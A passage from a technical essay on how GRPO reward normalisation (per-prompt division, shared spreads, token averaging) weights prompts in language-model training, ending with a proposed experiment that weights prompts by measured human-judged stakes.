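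Durian (ICML 2026) divides rewards by a spread shared among prompts of similar difficulty, so chance can't give one prompt a much smaller divisor than similar prompts. But if difficulty means the success rate and rewards are binary, similar prompts already have similar spreads. Sharing them would then mostly remove random variation and keep GRPO's extra weight on very hard and very easy prompts.

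### Whether the prompts compete

When prompts don't compete, the weights mainly affect how fast the model learns. Most of these tests used only mathematics problems, and Ge and colleagues' measurements suggest that such problems rarely conflict directly. Khatri and colleagues found similar performance ceilings, which fits this account.

Countdown doesn't fit this explanation, because its puzzles are all of one kind and the divisor still made a large difference at 1.5 billion parameters. The competition there was mostly between two ways of earning reward on the same puzzle, formatting an answer and solving it. A proper test of the explanation would vary both the divisor and the amount of conflict, for example by training on mathematics alone and then on a mixture where progress on one task hurts another.

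These tests also differ in how they average over tokens, so two with the same divisor can still weight their prompts very differently. Averaging over all tokens in a batch gives a prompt with 8,000-token responses eight times the weight of one with 1,000-token responses, a bigger imbalance than the divisor usually creates. Khatri and colleagues reached the highest ceiling when every prompt had the same total weight. *Tricks or Traps?* reports that averaging over all tokens worked better for base models, while averaging within each response first was usually better for models that had already been trained further.

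None of these explanations covers every result. The best-fitting pattern is that per-prompt division does little harm when rewards are binary and most prompts are moderately difficult, but more harm when some groups have unusually small spreads, either because of a minor reward or because successes are rare.

### What average accuracy leaves out

Almost all of these tests measure average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, and average success is also what mean-centring maximizes. When GRPO matches mean-centring on this measure, its reweighting has done little to reduce average success. When GRPO scores higher, as in Ge and colleagues' experiments, the likely reason is faster or steadier training, because its weights aren't designed to maximize the average.

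A benchmark's average accuracy weights every question equally, which is fine if the questions are equally important. Suppose instead that a developer tests two training rules on 100 medical questions and 900 requests for thank-you notes, and considers a good medical answer ten times as important as a good note. The gains here are invented and are given in percentage points.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
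|---|---|---|
| Gain on medical questions | 2 | 8 |
| Gain on thank-you notes | 6 | 5 |
| Average over all prompts | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Average with medical questions counted ten times | 3.9 | 6.6 |

Rule A has slightly better average accuracy, but rule B is much better for this developer. A reader who saw only the published averages would miss this difference and could take the near-tie as evidence that the choice of rule doesn't matter.

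Averaging across benchmarks also weights questions unequally. *Save the Good Prefix* gives eight benchmarks equal weight, although AIME has 30 questions and MATH-500 has 500. One AIME question therefore counts about 17 times as much as one MATH-500 question because of the benchmarks' sizes, not because anyone judged competition questions to matter more. For the 8-billion-parameter model with partial credit, the February 2025 problems from the HMMT competition alone account for 44% of the gain from removing the division.

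### An experiment with measured stakes

A better test would measure each prompt's stakes before training and report results separately for high-stakes and low-stakes prompts. Whitfill and Slocum's experiments with priced improvements came close, but they compared versions of DPO rather than ways of scaling rewards in GRPO.

The experiment could use several thousand prompts of about ten kinds, such as medical questions, legal questions, spelling corrections and thank-you notes. Before training, people would see pairs of responses from the starting model, without the rewards, and judge how much each improvement matters. They would either say how much they would pay for it or trade it against improvements on other kinds of prompt. A second group would repeat some of the judgments to check their reliability.

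High-stakes prompts may also have larger differences in reward, in which case a common scale would do well because the grader's rewards already reflected the stakes. One version of the experiment should therefore select prompts so that stakes are unrelated to differences in reward, including some medical questions where the rewards hardly differ and some thank-you notes where they differ a lot. Another version should keep the natural mixture of prompts to show how well a real grader's rewards track the stakes.

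Each version would train the same starting model with four rules:

- mean-centring only
- common scaling
- per-prompt standardization
- mean-centring after rescaling each prompt's rewards so that the gaps between responses match the measured stakes

Every rule should get the same number of learning-rate trials and several runs with different random seeds. Any penalty for drifting from the starting model needs tuning too. Improving on some prompts must also hurt performance on others, or all four rules could produce the same result. Training on each kind of prompt alone would show how much the others reduce performance on it.

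Other people, who didn't set the stakes or help build the grader, would then judge the trained models' responses. The main result would be the improvement at each level of stakes. If $q_k$ is the share of prompts of kind $k$, $w_k$ the measured value of a successful response and $\Delta p_k$ the change in success rate, the total value gained per prompt is

$$\sum_k q_k\,w_k\,\Delta p_k.$$

For simplicity, the formula treats responses as good or bad and gives every prompt of one kind the same stakes.

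Comparing models on high-stakes prompts requires a large separate sample of those prompts. With 1,000 of them, one answer to each and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points for one model and 2.2 for the difference between two, so a 3-point gap could easily be chance. Testing both models on the same prompts and sampling several answers to each would reduce the error, but AIME's 30 questions would be far too few.

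If rescaling by the measured stakes didn't improve high-stakes responses, the weights would hardly matter at that scale, and a developer could choose a divisor for speed and stability. If it did improve them, the ordinary rule with the closest total value would be the best substitute when nobody has measured the stakes. Common scaling could do well in the natural mixture but badly in the version where spread and stakes are unrelated, which would mean its success depends on how the grader's spread relates to the stakes.
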